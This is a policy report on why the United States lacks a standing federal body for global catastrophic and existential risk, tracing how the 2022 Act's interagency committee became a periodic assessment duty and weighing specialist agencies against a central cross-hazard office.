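# Why the United States has no standing federal body for catastrophic and existential risk

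## What a standing body would be, and what exists now

The United States government divides its work on very large disasters among many agencies. NASA looks for asteroids that might hit the Earth, the Department of Health and Human Services prepares for epidemics, the Department of Energy maintains the nuclear stockpile, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) organizes relief after disasters. The most extreme events these agencies deal with could kill millions of people or end civilization, and researchers call these global catastrophic and existential risks. No permanent federal office is responsible for assessing all such risks together and identifying which of them the country is neglecting. Congress came closest to creating one in 2022, when it considered a proposal for an interagency committee but ended up requiring only a periodic report.

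### The terms in US law

That requirement came in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 (the 2022 Act), which Congress passed as part of that year's defense authorization law. The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Both definitions are now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. Congress attached no death toll or probability to either term, so officials could reasonably disagree about whether, for example, a pandemic several times deadlier than Covid-19 would qualify.

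The Act also defines a looser term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", which covers anything that might destroy critical infrastructure, cause its systemic failure, or significantly harm civilization. Its examples include nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt and drastic climate shifts, supervolcanoes, asteroid or comet collisions, and accidents or attacks involving emerging technologies. Under this definition, a long nationwide blackout could count as a threat even if the rest of the world were unaffected.

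A "catastrophic incident" is smaller than a global catastrophe. It is a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in an area, as Hurricane Katrina did in 2005. After a hurricane, help can come from places the storm missed. A nuclear war or severe pandemic might leave few unaffected places, so experience with hurricanes is only a partial guide to handling one.

Philosophers often use "existential risk" more broadly than Congress did, to mean anything that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. They would include a collapse from which survivors never recovered, which the legal definition treats as catastrophic but not existential. The difference matters little for the design of a federal office, since the 2022 Act covers both categories.

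### Four tests for a standing body

In this report, a standing body is one that meets four tests. A statute must create it and set no end date, so that only another statute can abolish it. It must have its own staff positions and not rely only on people detailed (lent) by other agencies, which can recall them. It must have its own budget, so that it doesn't depend on others' willingness to fund it. Its remit must cover several kinds of catastrophic risk and include comparing them before a catastrophe occurs.

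The table applies these tests to the main candidates.

| Body | Permanent in law | Own staff | Own budget | Remit across catastrophic risks | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part: relief after almost any disaster, little on prevention or comparison | Operating in July 2026 |
| National Security Council staff | The council is; its units are not | Yes, though many are on loan | Yes, voted yearly | Broad, but with no standing duty to cover these risks | National security adviser in post in November 2026 |
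| White House pandemic office (OPPR) | Yes | Up to 25 in law; one official on loan in July 2026 | No sum in its statute | No: biological threats only | Director named to another post on November 30, 2026 |
| NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office | Yes | Yes | Yes, inside NASA's | No: asteroids and comets only | At work in 2025 |
| Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No: the department set it up | Yes, inside its parent institute | A share of its parent's | No: AI only | Renamed and at work in 2025 |
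| Duty to report under the 2022 Act | Yes | No | No | Yes | Next report due by December 2033 |

FEMA comes closest. Under its all-hazards approach, it plans for the consequences that many disasters share, such as people without food, water or shelter, instead of planning for each kind of disaster separately. It has a statute, a workforce and a large disaster fund. But most of the money it commits from that fund goes to emergency response and to rebuilding public facilities, according to *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. Some scholars, insurers and nonprofits complain that the law puts too much emphasis on relief after a disaster. FEMA is not responsible for preventing a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, or for deciding which of the two deserves more attention. Someone who thinks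 that readiness for the aftermath is what matters would say that FEMA passes all four tests, and that view deserves to be taken seriously. Whether it is right depends on whether a country can recover from the worst catastrophes.

The National Security Council is the forum in which the president's senior advisers settle foreign and defense policy. Its staff belongs to the Executive Office of the President, the group of White House bodies that serve the president directly. The council can take up any subject in the table, but it has no fixed obligation to do so, since a president can open or close a pandemic unit without asking Congress. *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a tracker from the health policy research organization KFF, listed Marco Rubio in the council's top staff post as of November 10, 2026, when he was also secretary of state.

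Staff turnover is also a problem. In 2025 President Trump signed an order on research that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of up to 180 days for new guidelines. More than a year later, the guidelines had not appeared. *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, an article by the news outlet NOTUS, cites an anonymous former official who said the people handling the issue at the council and at the White House science office kept changing. This is only one account, but it fits what one would expect of a staff that each president rebuilds.

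The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) shows how much law and practice can differ. Its founding statute, the U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, places it in the Executive Office of the President, with a director, up to two associate directors and no expiry date. The director advises the president, coordinates the agencies and chairs a working group drawn from several departments. A similar office for catastrophic risks, rather than biological threats, would be roughly the standing body the United States lacks. But the director "may" appoint "not more than 25" employees, so the statute sets a maximum number of staff but no minimum.

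NOTUS reported that the office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024 and none from the middle of 2025. In early July 2026 the White House put Sara Brenner, a health official on loan from the Department of Health and Human Services, in charge. A spokesperson said three White House councils were sharing responsibility for pandemic preparedness. KFF still listed Brenner as director on November 10. On November 30 the administration made her acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026), which reported no successor at OPPR. At the start of December 2026 the office still existed in law, but it was unclear whether anyone worked there.

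The NASA and Commerce offices each deal with a single hazard, so their remits are too narrow to qualify, whatever their legal basis. Both were operating in 2025, which is good but not conclusive evidence that they were still open at the end of 2026.

The duty to report under the 2022 Act has the opposite weakness. Its remit is the widest in the table, but it came with no office, staff or fund. The secretary of homeland security and the FEMA administrator must consult senior officials from across the government, from the national security adviser to the secretary of transportation. The secretary then sends four congressional committees an assessment that includes expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, a list of threats, including very unlikely ones, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years. The U.S. Code sets the first deadline at one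 year after December 23, 2022, and requires a new report every ten years after that. Each report must also propose ways for the government to assess these risks "on an ongoing basis", which suggests that no office was already doing so.

The 2022 Act and OPPR's statute became law six days apart in late December 2022. Congress was evidently willing to require work across all the hazards and to create a permanent White House office, but it did not create a permanent office to cover all the hazards.

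### Two ways to create one

Congress could create a standing body by statute, or a president could set one up by executive order.

The statutory route begins when a member of Congress introduces a bill. The chamber's presiding officer, on the advice of its parliamentarian, then refers it to one or more committees based on committee jurisdiction, the set of subjects over which each committee may consider bills and oversee agencies. A committee can hold hearings, amend the bill and vote to send it to the full chamber, but most bills get no committee action. The House and the Senate must both pass the same text, and in the Senate a minority can usually force supporters to find 60 votes out of 100. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and two thirds of each chamber can override a veto. A bill that has not completed these steps when the two-year Congress ends has to start again.

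A current bill to reorganize FEMA shows how slowly Congress can move even when a bill has more advantages than most proposals for a new office would have. H.R. 4669 would take FEMA out of the Department of Homeland Security and make it independent again. Its sponsor, Sam Graves, chairs the House committee with jurisdiction over FEMA's disaster work, and the committee's senior Democrat joined him in introducing it. The committee approved the bill 57 to 3 on September 3, 2025. By the end of June 2026 it had 87 co-sponsors from both parties and the support of the main associations of emergency managers, cities and counties. Yet in July 2026, ten months after the vote, the Congressional Research Service found that the committee had not formally reported the bill to the House and that no senator had introduced a companion.

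Sponsors of smaller measures often avoid the wait by attaching them to a large bill that Congress has to pass. Congress passed both the 2022 Act and OPPR's statute this way.

A statute like OPPR's allows an office to exist but does not fund it. Congress provides the money separately, in appropriations acts that it must pass every year. The money for the Executive Office of the President is in the financial services and general government bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Services and General Government (FSGG) FY2026 Appropriations* (2026). Most health programs depend on a different bill, which covers labor, health and education. For fiscal year 2026, which began on October 1, 2025, the president did not sign that bill's funding into law until February 3, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*.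 Until a full-year bill passes, agencies run on stopgap funding or stop much of their work. A new office therefore needs approval once to exist and then every year for its funding, from a different set of legislators.

An executive order avoids nearly all of this. The president signs a document directing the executive branch to do something, and it can take effect the same day. President Trump ordered a review council for FEMA on the fourth day of his second term, but the council's report, due in October 2025, did not come out until May 2026. The order could not give the council power over matters that Congress has fixed by law, and the Congressional Research Service judges that many of the council's recommendations probably need legislation. A president cannot appropriate money by order either, so a body created this way has to use funds and people that agencies already have. The next president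 can revoke the order, or leave it in place and stop calling meetings.

A body created by executive order can outlast one created by statute. FEMA began with an executive order in 1979 and survived long enough for Congress to include it in the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Congress provided in 2006 for a National Advisory Council of outside experts to advise FEMA's head, but the second Trump administration disbanded it. Still, an office created by statute can remain in law while it is vacant, so the White House needed no new law when it wanted a pandemic director again in July 2026.

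### Telling structural obstacles from contingent ones

The obstacles to creating a standing body can be structural or contingent. Structural obstacles are rooted in the Constitution, the rules of the House or Senate, or lasting electoral incentives, and would survive almost any election. A single president, a single Congress or a change in public mood could remove a contingent obstacle, perhaps as soon as the next election. Whether an obstacle has outlasted changes of party helps show which kind it is.

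OPPR's vacancies are clearly reversible. They come from one administration's staffing decisions, the previous administration had filled the positions, and the president could fill them again within weeks. The yearly appropriations cycle is almost as clearly a lasting constraint. The Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation made by law, both parties have worked under that rule since 1789, and no president can waive it.

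Committee jurisdiction is harder to classify. The House adopts its rules every two years by majority vote, so in principle a single Congress could redraw the jurisdictions of all House committees. But the members who would have to vote for this include those who would lose power. We therefore have to ask who would want to remove an obstacle as well as who has the legal authority to do so. An obstacle's long survival can also mislead, since it may have lasted only because nobody tried to remove it. When the answers conflict, an obstacle counts as structural only if it has held under both parties and no single officeholder could lift it.

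## How the 2022 proposal for a committee became a periodic report

On June 23, 2022, Senator Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill that became the 2022 Act, with Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, as co-sponsor. Peters chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which received the bill, and Portman was the committee's senior Republican. The first purpose in the bill's official title was to establish "an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk". Six months later Congress enacted much of the rest of the bill without establishing the interagency committee.

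### The committee in the original bill

As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) gave the president 90 days to set up the committee. It would have brought together senior officials from sixteen departments and offices, including NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. FEMA's deputy administrator for resilience and a representative of the president would have co-chaired it.

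In the first year, the committee would have helped the president write an assessment of the risks and a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs, such as food, water and shelter, after a catastrophe. Within 180 days of the assessment, the president would have reported on the government's plans for keeping its essential functions running in an emergency. The president would have had 90 days after the strategy to issue a plan for carrying it out. The Department of Homeland Security would then have had a year to test that plan in a national exercise, and a last report to Congress would have followed within another year.

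If everyone had met these deadlines, the committee would have finished its assigned work a little more than three years after the bill became law. The bill did not require the committee to close then, but gave it no reason to keep meeting. It also provided no staff positions or money. The committee would have met only two of the four tests for a standing body: permanence in law and a remit across the hazards. Even if passed unchanged, the bill would have created a forum for agencies rather than an office with its own staff.

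Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Mike Rogers, argued for the bill in an op-ed for the news site Breaking Defense. Carson had also been under secretary of the Army, and Rogers had chaired the House intelligence committee. They complained that agencies handled these threats separately, each with its own priorities and sense of urgency, and wrote that nobody in government had ever assessed all the risks together or made a plan for them. They stressed the bill's assessment and its review of continuity plans, but did not argue for the committee itself. Congress eventually kept the assessment and dropped the review.

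### The changes from July to December

Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, and Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House. Mark Green, a Tennessee Republican, tried to attach the proposal to the annual defense authorization bill. His July 5 proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–54* (2022), copied the Senate bill almost word for word, including the committee. Less than two weeks after the Senate bill's introduction, the committee was still part of the plan in both chambers.

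The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs took up the bill on August 3. Portman and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, offered a substitute, an amendment that replaces a bill's whole text. The committee's report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), lists ten senators as present, six Democrats and four Republicans. They approved the substitute by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, signed on as co-sponsors three days later.

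The substitute, drafted with technical help from federal agencies, kept the interagency committee and in some ways strengthened it. It added the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the head of USAID and the Army Corps of Engineers to the membership, and it required a new assessment every ten years, which would have given the committee recurring work. It also specified that nothing in the bill would override the FEMA administrator's existing authority over civilian emergencies.

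A less visible change in the substitute weakened the bill. The original required a civilian strategy within one year. The substitute made the strategy an annex to the government's existing emergency plans and removed the deadline, which Congress never restored.

The committee was dropped from the proposal on October 11, when Jack Reed, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, submitted an amendment to the defense bill on behalf of Peters and Portman. The amendment was a long package of homeland security measures, on subjects from satellite cybersecurity to the safety of places of worship, and it began with a shortened version of the catastrophic risk bill (Congressional Record, 2022). This version removed the president's duties and required the secretary of homeland security to "conduct an assessment" after consulting other agencies. It also dropped the review of continuity plans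 and the director of national intelligence, and added the secretary of transportation to the list of officials to consult. The Senate ordered the amendment to "lie on the table", holding the text for possible later use without deciding on it.

The enacted law follows the October text closely, but Congress made several further edits. It made the FEMA administrator a joint leader with the secretary instead of one of the people to consult, and it changed "conduct" to "coordinate". It dropped the chair of the Federal Reserve from the text and the financial sector from a list of systems that planners should assume might fail. Congress also removed a review of intelligence collection and early warning. The forecast of whether risk would rise or fall now covers ten years instead of 30. Under a new clause in the U.S. Code, the Act gives the secretary no new authority "except to coordinate and facilitate"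 the assessments and reports.

The definition of "global catastrophic and existential threats" also changed. Earlier versions covered only dangers to civilization as a whole. The enacted version adds the systemic failure of critical infrastructure, which brings it closer to the ordinary concerns of a homeland security department.

The table lists the versions in the order they were written, because the order in which the Senate published them can be misleading. The Senate bill approved in August, which still included the committee, was not published until December 13. Peters and Portman had put a text without the committee on record two months before that, and the law was enacted on December 23.

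| | Introduced, June 23 | Approved by the Senate panel, August 3 | Senate defense amendment, October 11 | Enacted, December 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | President, with the committee's support | President, with the committee's support | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of homeland security and FEMA administrator |
| Interagency committee | Within 90 days | Within 90 days | None | None |
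| Agencies named | Intelligence director and Federal Reserve chair in; Transportation absent | Joint Chiefs chairman, foreign aid agency and Army engineers added | Intelligence director out; Transportation in | Federal Reserve chair out |
| Assessments | One | Every ten years | Every ten years | Every ten years |
| Money authorized | None | None | None | None |
| Clause protecting FEMA | None | FEMA's emergency authority stands | FEMA's emergency authority stands | Same, and the secretary gains no new authority beyond coordination |
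| Review of continuity plans | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for civilian strategy | One year | None | None | None |
| Openness | Assessment unclassified, strategy public | Assessment unclassified, strategy public | No requirement | No requirement |

The text became law as part of the defense act, so members of Congress voted on it along with everything else in that act. The only separate vote on the proposal was the voice vote in August, when it still called for a committee.

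### Possible reasons for dropping the committee

The October amendment is legislative text and gives no reason for the change. The Senate panel's December report does not discuss the change either, because it covers the August version and presents the committee as the bill's main way of reducing the danger. The explanations below are inferences from the texts.

Cost is an unlikely reason for the change. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, reviewed the August version in November 2022. It found that the bill would not affect direct spending, the kind that continues without yearly appropriations, and would change revenues by at most $500,000 over ten years. The office did not estimate the cost of carrying out the bill, but a committee without staff would have needed little except officials' time.

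Peters and Portman were willing to propose a standing council on another subject. Their October package would have created an Economic Security Council inside the Department of Homeland Security, meeting at least quarterly. It also provided for funding to help communities prepare for technological hazards. The catastrophic risk bill included neither a standing council nor funding.

The members of the Economic Security Council would all have worked for one secretary, however, whereas the risk committee would have drawn on the whole government and answered to the president. The October text transferred every duty in the bill from the president to the secretary of homeland security. That left no place for a committee that the president had to create and the president's representative would co-chair. Most plausibly, somebody wanted the White House out of the bill, and the committee was dropped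 as a result. It is harder to guess who. The White House may have disliked Congress telling it how to organize itself, or the sponsors may have wanted a bill that dealt mostly with the department their own panel oversees.

Some of the other edits look like attempts to protect territory. They removed the intelligence director first and the review of intelligence collection later. They removed the Federal Reserve chair and the financial sector together. FEMA gained a protective clause in August and joint leadership by December, while the secretary of homeland security, who oversees FEMA, received an explicit limit on new powers. Each of these changes would have reassured an agency or a congressional committee that oversees one. But the pattern is incomplete, because the departments of Defense, Energy and the Treasury stayed on the list throughout, even though they also have powerful overseers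 in Congress.

It is also uncertain how much the committee would have achieved. In May 2025, Jared Brown, executive director of the global catastrophic risk nonprofit Global Shield, told the Senate Banking Committee about a similar body. Congress set it up in 2009 to coordinate how agencies use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' in an emergency and pay companies to expand production. In his testimony, *The DPA and Preparing the Nation for Global Catastrophic Risk*, Brown said that under several administrations the committee had failed to deliver the regular reports the law required and its members had not provided real leadership. He wanted Congress to keep the committee and give it senior leaders and resources. The committee proposed in 2022 would have had senior members, but the bill gave it no resources.

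Still, losing the committee mattered. It would have had named chairs and continued to exist between assessments, so members of Congress could have asked specific people what they were doing in those years. Under the enacted law, the other agencies take part only when the Department of Homeland Security prepares an assessment or a plan.

Supporters could still cite the 2022 law as official recognition of these threats, which has some value to an advocate even without an office to go with it. Brown's testimony about renewing the Defense Production Act, for example, cited the law as evidence that Congress took the threats seriously.

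### The RAND assessment

The law made the first report due on December 23, 2023. The department and FEMA had the analysis done by RAND, a nonprofit research organization that runs a federally funded research center for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers the five hazards the Act names and adds artificial intelligence, which the Act includes only under emerging technologies. The researchers ran their database searches on September 11, 2023, about three months before the deadline. RAND announced the finished study in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on October 31, 2024, ten months after the deadline.

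The study may not be the report that the law requires the secretary to send to Congress. Willis and colleagues described their work as useful for "informing FEMA's response" to the Act and noted that it did not necessarily reflect the department's official views. Two weeks after its publication, however, Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024) called it the department's own first assessment. It is unclear whether the secretary also sent Congress a formal report.

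Willis and colleagues reviewed unclassified research, most of it from 2013 to 2023, and did no new experiments or modeling. They asked the same questions about each hazard: how it could lead to catastrophe, what the consequences would be, how good the evidence is, whether the risk is changing and what anyone could do about it. They sorted the consequences into four groups: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of "human capability", by which they meant such things as health and control over one's surroundings. They looked beyond deaths because an event could kill relatively few people and still stop a society from functioning.

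There was little literature on some of the hazards. A search of the main database for work on catastrophic risk and the six hazards returned 625 items, of which 251 concerned climate change, 88 concerned AI, and only 16 concerned supervolcanoes.

Willis and colleagues listed the tasks from the Act that they had taken on, and the list does not include the 30-year estimate of total risk. They gave two reasons for not making probabilities central to their work. The evidence on several hazards is so poor that they would have had little confidence in any number, even one drawn from a careful survey of experts. They also thought the hazards arise in such different ways that a single scale would hide more than it revealed.

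The table sets out the main findings of Willis and colleagues for each hazard.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Direction over ten years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Rising, by an unknown amount | Little data and little rigorous modeling |
| Asteroids and comets | An object about 3 km across hits roughly every 10 million years | Steady or falling | Geological record and astronomical observations |
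| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century range from negligible to above 80% | Rising | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Severe climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Rising | Strong for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades |
| Severe pandemics | Human behavior is making them more likely | Rising | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens |
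| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Steady | Clear that they happen, limited on when, where and with what global effects |

The law's 30-year estimate is simple to calculate for the two natural hazards. At a constant rate, the chance of a supereruption in any 30 years is about 1 in 500, and the chance of a 3-kilometer impact is about 1 in 330,000. No similar calculation is possible for nuclear war, and the published estimates of its probability cover nearly the whole range from zero to one. A total for all six hazards would depend almost entirely on the chosen estimate for nuclear war and a guess about AI. This makes the RAND team's caution easier to defend, but Congress did not get the number it asked for. An official deciding which risk the country is neglecting needs some way to compare them, and a shared list of questions only partly provides one.

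The team also acknowledged how little anyone knows about the later stages of a catastrophe. They had high confidence that people would recover from lesser disasters, medium confidence in the historical lessons about recovering from catastrophic ones, and low confidence in any account of how a catastrophe would lead to the collapse of civilization or human extinction. The law therefore separates catastrophic from existential risk at the point where the evidence is weakest.

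Overall, they judged that global catastrophic risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade. They named four common influences on it: the pace of technology, weak national and international governance, slow progress in human development, and the way one hazard can set off another. A severe pandemic, for example, could raise the risk of war and leave governments less able to respond to an approaching asteroid.

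The study closes with five recommendations:

- Agencies should take the full range of consequences into account when they assess these risks.
- The federal government should fund a larger and better coordinated research program.
- Governments should write plans for the hazards they understand well enough.
- Countries should cooperate more on the hazards that cross borders.
- Planners should test their strategies against many possible futures where the uncertainty will not go away.

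Willis and colleagues called for coordination across agencies, including joint research funding and a "whole-of-government approach". They thought that FEMA and the rest of the government could start at once on hazards with regional effects and good evidence, such as small asteroids and stronger hurricanes. They expected the other hazards to require new methods and stronger institutions. The study described continuing work, but none of its five recommendations proposes a permanent federal office to do it, or the interagency committee that Congress had dropped.

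Some findings become outdated faster than others. The rate of supereruptions will be the same in 2033 as it was in 2023, but the AI findings draw on research published before October 2023, and the Act requires no new assessment until December 2033. A standing body could have revised the AI findings whenever the evidence changed.

### The annex and the exercise

Besides the assessment, the Act requires the department to add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan. These plans set out how federal agencies work together in an emergency, and one of them, FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan*, covers the period after an incident. The annex must contain the strategy for keeping civilians alive and safe that the original bill had assigned to the president.

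The assumptions that the U.S. Code attaches to this strategy distinguish it from an ordinary disaster plan. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the emergency is too large for the usual disaster laws. They must also assume that the armed forces are fighting a war or cannot help much for some other reason. Because these assumptions rule out nearly all outside help, the strategy has to include ways to make households and towns less dependent on federal relief, public alerts in periods of heightened danger, and agreements with allies for supplies.

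Within a year of adding the annex, the FEMA administrator must lead an exercise to test the strategy. The secretary then has another year to send Congress a report on how it went.

It is uncertain whether any of this has happened. The RAND team wrote in 2024 that their analysis would serve as the foundation for the Act's other requirements, which suggests that the annex was still to come. Brown did not mention the annex or the exercise at the May 2025 hearing, but that hearing was about a different law. Even if there is no public document, FEMA could have finished the annex and kept it private, because the enacted law, unlike the original bill, does not require the government to publish the strategy.

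The same uncertainty applies to the 2026 National Level Exercise, one of FEMA's large periodic tests of national preparedness. The Act requires an exercise that tests the strategy in the annex, so the 2026 exercise would count only if the annex already existed and the exercise used it.

The Act sets no deadline for the annex. The deadline for the exercise depends on the annex, and the deadline for the final report depends on the exercise, so the department can delay both without missing a deadline by putting off the annex.

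## The argument that no single body is needed

Congress may have had good reasons to drop the interagency committee. A government that leaves asteroids to NASA and epidemics to its health department isn't necessarily neglecting either, and a new office might not be worth the time it would take from officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, which supported the original bill, concedes that some people might call the proposed body "unnecessary bureaucracy". It answers only that the stakes are too high to take chances, which is a good reason to prepare for catastrophes but does not show that a committee would help.

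### The case for specialist agencies

Preventing one kind of catastrophe has little in common with preventing another. Astronomers look for asteroids and engineers work out how to push them off course. Diplomats and military officers try to lower the chance of nuclear war, while virologists and laboratory inspectors work on pandemics. The RAND study by Willis and colleagues lists preventive measures for six hazards, and the measures hardly overlap. An office of twenty or thirty generalists would depend on the specialist agencies for almost all of its information.

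Those agencies also have laboratories, contracts, legal powers and staff who have spent their careers on one problem, and Congress knows whom to question when something goes wrong.

The government also already has a general emergency coordinator, FEMA. It mostly works under the Stafford Act, which lets the president send federal aid after a disaster. But the president or the secretary of homeland security can also ask it to coordinate the response to other incidents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*. The same study found that the incidents needing FEMA's support had grown in number, scale and complexity, so the agency may have little time left for unlikely dangers.

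A skeptic would also doubt that a small office could do much if the agencies ignored it. The poor record of the Defense Production Act committee, which Brown described to the Senate, suggests that the committee in the 2022 bill might have achieved little. It is weaker evidence about how an office with its own staff and budget would perform.

Congress might make things worse by creating a single office for catastrophic risk. Officials at the Department of Agriculture, for example, might decide that a global crop failure was now that office's problem and stop working on it. This is plausible, since every agency has more urgent things to do, but it is only a prediction. The same worry would apply to any lead agency. The Department of Energy leads on energy emergencies, but FEMA and the Army Corps of Engineers still have their own jobs in a blackout because federal plans spell those jobs out.

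Britain has considered whether it needs a single body more openly than the United States has. A House of Lords committee on risk planning recommended a central office for preparedness. The UK Government (2022) agreed with the "spirit" of the committee's report, but ministers settled on a more modest arrangement. In a Lords debate, a minister described a new resilience directorate and crisis unit in the Cabinet Office, "working closely with departments which have sectoral responsibilities" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). In 2025, after a change of governing party, the government kept the system, in which a lead department prepares for each risk with support from the Cabinet Office.

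Two British governments of different parties left each hazard with a department, and American congressional politics had nothing to do with it, so the view that hazards belong with specialists is harder to dismiss as an excuse. However, the Cabinet Office has central staff whose work includes identifying and preparing for risks, so Britain is not an example of doing without a central body.

### The case for a body that looks across hazards

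Someone can accept that specialists should keep their hazards and still want a central body for the work that no specialist does.

The hazards share some causes and effects. In *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats*, Sepasspour (2023) argued that nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics, advanced technologies and space weather "branch out from common drivers", such as geopolitical competition and economic growth. The shared effects are easier to see. A nuclear war, a supereruption or a severe solar storm could each leave people without power, communications or food, and hungry households would need much the same help after any of them. The RAND study lists evacuation as a response to asteroids, nuclear war and supervolcanoes. But the researchers could not identify response and recovery measures for AI, because they were too unsure what an AI catastrophe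 would look like. A plan for shared consequences would therefore help with most of the hazards, but perhaps not all.

Somebody also has to compare the hazards when deciding how to spend money. The Federation of American Scientists put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at more than $16 trillion, and cited a White House estimate that $65 billion would help prevent the next pandemic. On those figures, the spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of another such pandemic by about 0.4 percentage points. That is a strong argument for pandemic preparedness, but the health department could spend the money without any new body. However, the department cannot easily judge whether the $65 billion would do more good if spent on preventing nuclear war.

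No office could make that comparison precisely, because so little is known about the probabilities. But the president and Congress already make it roughly when they fund work on all these hazards each year, whether or not anyone writes down the reasons.

The Trump administration also concluded that someone should compare risks, and it gave the job to existing officials. Its 2025 executive order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, moved policy away from the all-hazards approach and called for a National Risk Register within 240 days, by mid-November 2025. The order assigned the register to the national security adviser, working with the budget director, so the administration probably meant it to influence spending.

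The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* followed in June 2026. It directs resources toward the most significant risks instead of every possible threat, according to Mary Scott Nabers' summary, *White House plan targets stronger infrastructure, disaster preparedness* (2026). How well that works depends on how well the risks are ranked. The national security adviser and the budget director have the authority to rank them, and the budget director has more influence over spending than a new office would. But both have many other duties, and a new president usually replaces them.

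Some risks may also fall between agencies. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a survey of international institutions, found that international law covers nuclear weapons and climate change, though usually inadequately. It found that governments had largely or completely neglected catastrophic uses of AI and solar geoengineering (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight away). Because the survey covers international governance, it can only suggest where gaps in the US government might be.

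Experts in other countries have proposed central units to do this work. In New Zealand, Boyd and Wilson (2021) argued for a body that would be "anticipatory, central/aggregating, coordinating, apolitical, transparent, adaptive and accountable". The British Lords committee wanted its proposed office to have a government chief risk officer as head and a standing council of experts to provide "independent challenge". A committee member told the Lords that this was needed "to avoid complacency and groupthink" (Parallel Parliament, 2023). In the debate over the 2025 plan, a critic complained that spreading responsibility among departments had led to "nobody taking charge" (Westminster Brief, *Government Resilience Action Plan*).

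Independent scrutiny of departments' plans is a better answer to the complaint about extra meetings than coordination is. A department has little reason to look for flaws in its own plans, but outsiders with enough time and access could find them without taking over responsibility for any hazard.

### A long loss of power and food

Many kinds of catastrophe could cut off electricity and food for a long time, so planning for such a loss is a fair test of both arguments. FEMA's *Power Outage Incident Annex* (2025) sets out what federal agencies would do in a long blackout. The plan is "source agnostic", meaning it applies whether the cause is a storm, space weather, an asteroid, an accident or an attack. This supports the specialist view, because FEMA planned for a consequence that many catastrophes share without needing a new body.

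The table shows who would do what. Except for the risk register, it is based on FEMA's annex.

| Task | Who has it now | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the grid | More than 3,200 electric companies | For-profit companies, which serve over two thirds of the population, can get federal disaster aid only in rare cases |
| Coordinate federal help for the energy industry | Department of Energy | The companies stay in control of repairs |
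| Provide emergency food, water and shelter | FEMA, with the states | Supplies would be short, so officials would have to choose whom to help first |
| Supply temporary power to critical sites | Army Corps of Engineers | The federal government has few generators of its own |
| Keep water and sewage systems running | Local utilities, with help from the Environmental Protection Agency | Some plants have little backup power and might shut down |
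| Restore phone and data networks | Network operators, with help from the Department of Homeland Security | Repairs depend on power, fuel and access to sites |
| Help people buy food | Department of Agriculture | Benefits are useful only if shops have food and can take payment |
| Increase the food supply if the country runs short for months | Nobody in the annex's list of federal roles | No plan for it in the annex |
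| Compare spending on outages with spending on other dangers | Nobody in the annex; the national security adviser, through the risk register | No permanent staff for the task |

Most of the immediate tasks are assigned to an agency, and the lead agencies know their roles. The Department of Energy (2022), for example, describes itself as the lead agency for energy emergencies. A new body would probably add little in a blackout of a few weeks in one part of the country.

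The plan looks weaker for a longer or wider blackout. FEMA would first send help to areas likely to regain power within two weeks, partly so that they could take in people from places facing longer outages. It would send selected help to crowded areas that people could not or would not leave. This makes sense for a regional disaster, but if most of the country lost power for months, few places could take anyone in.

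FEMA's examples are also regional. In 2003, more than 50 million people in the Midwest and Northeast lost power for up to four days. In 2017, Hurricane Maria cut power to 3.7 million Puerto Ricans, and FEMA responded with its longest sustained airlift of food and water. In both cases, most of the country still had electricity. Backup power would help only briefly, because hospitals with emergency departments have generator power for only a few days, and FEMA expects about 15% of backup generators to fail after 24 hours of continuous use.

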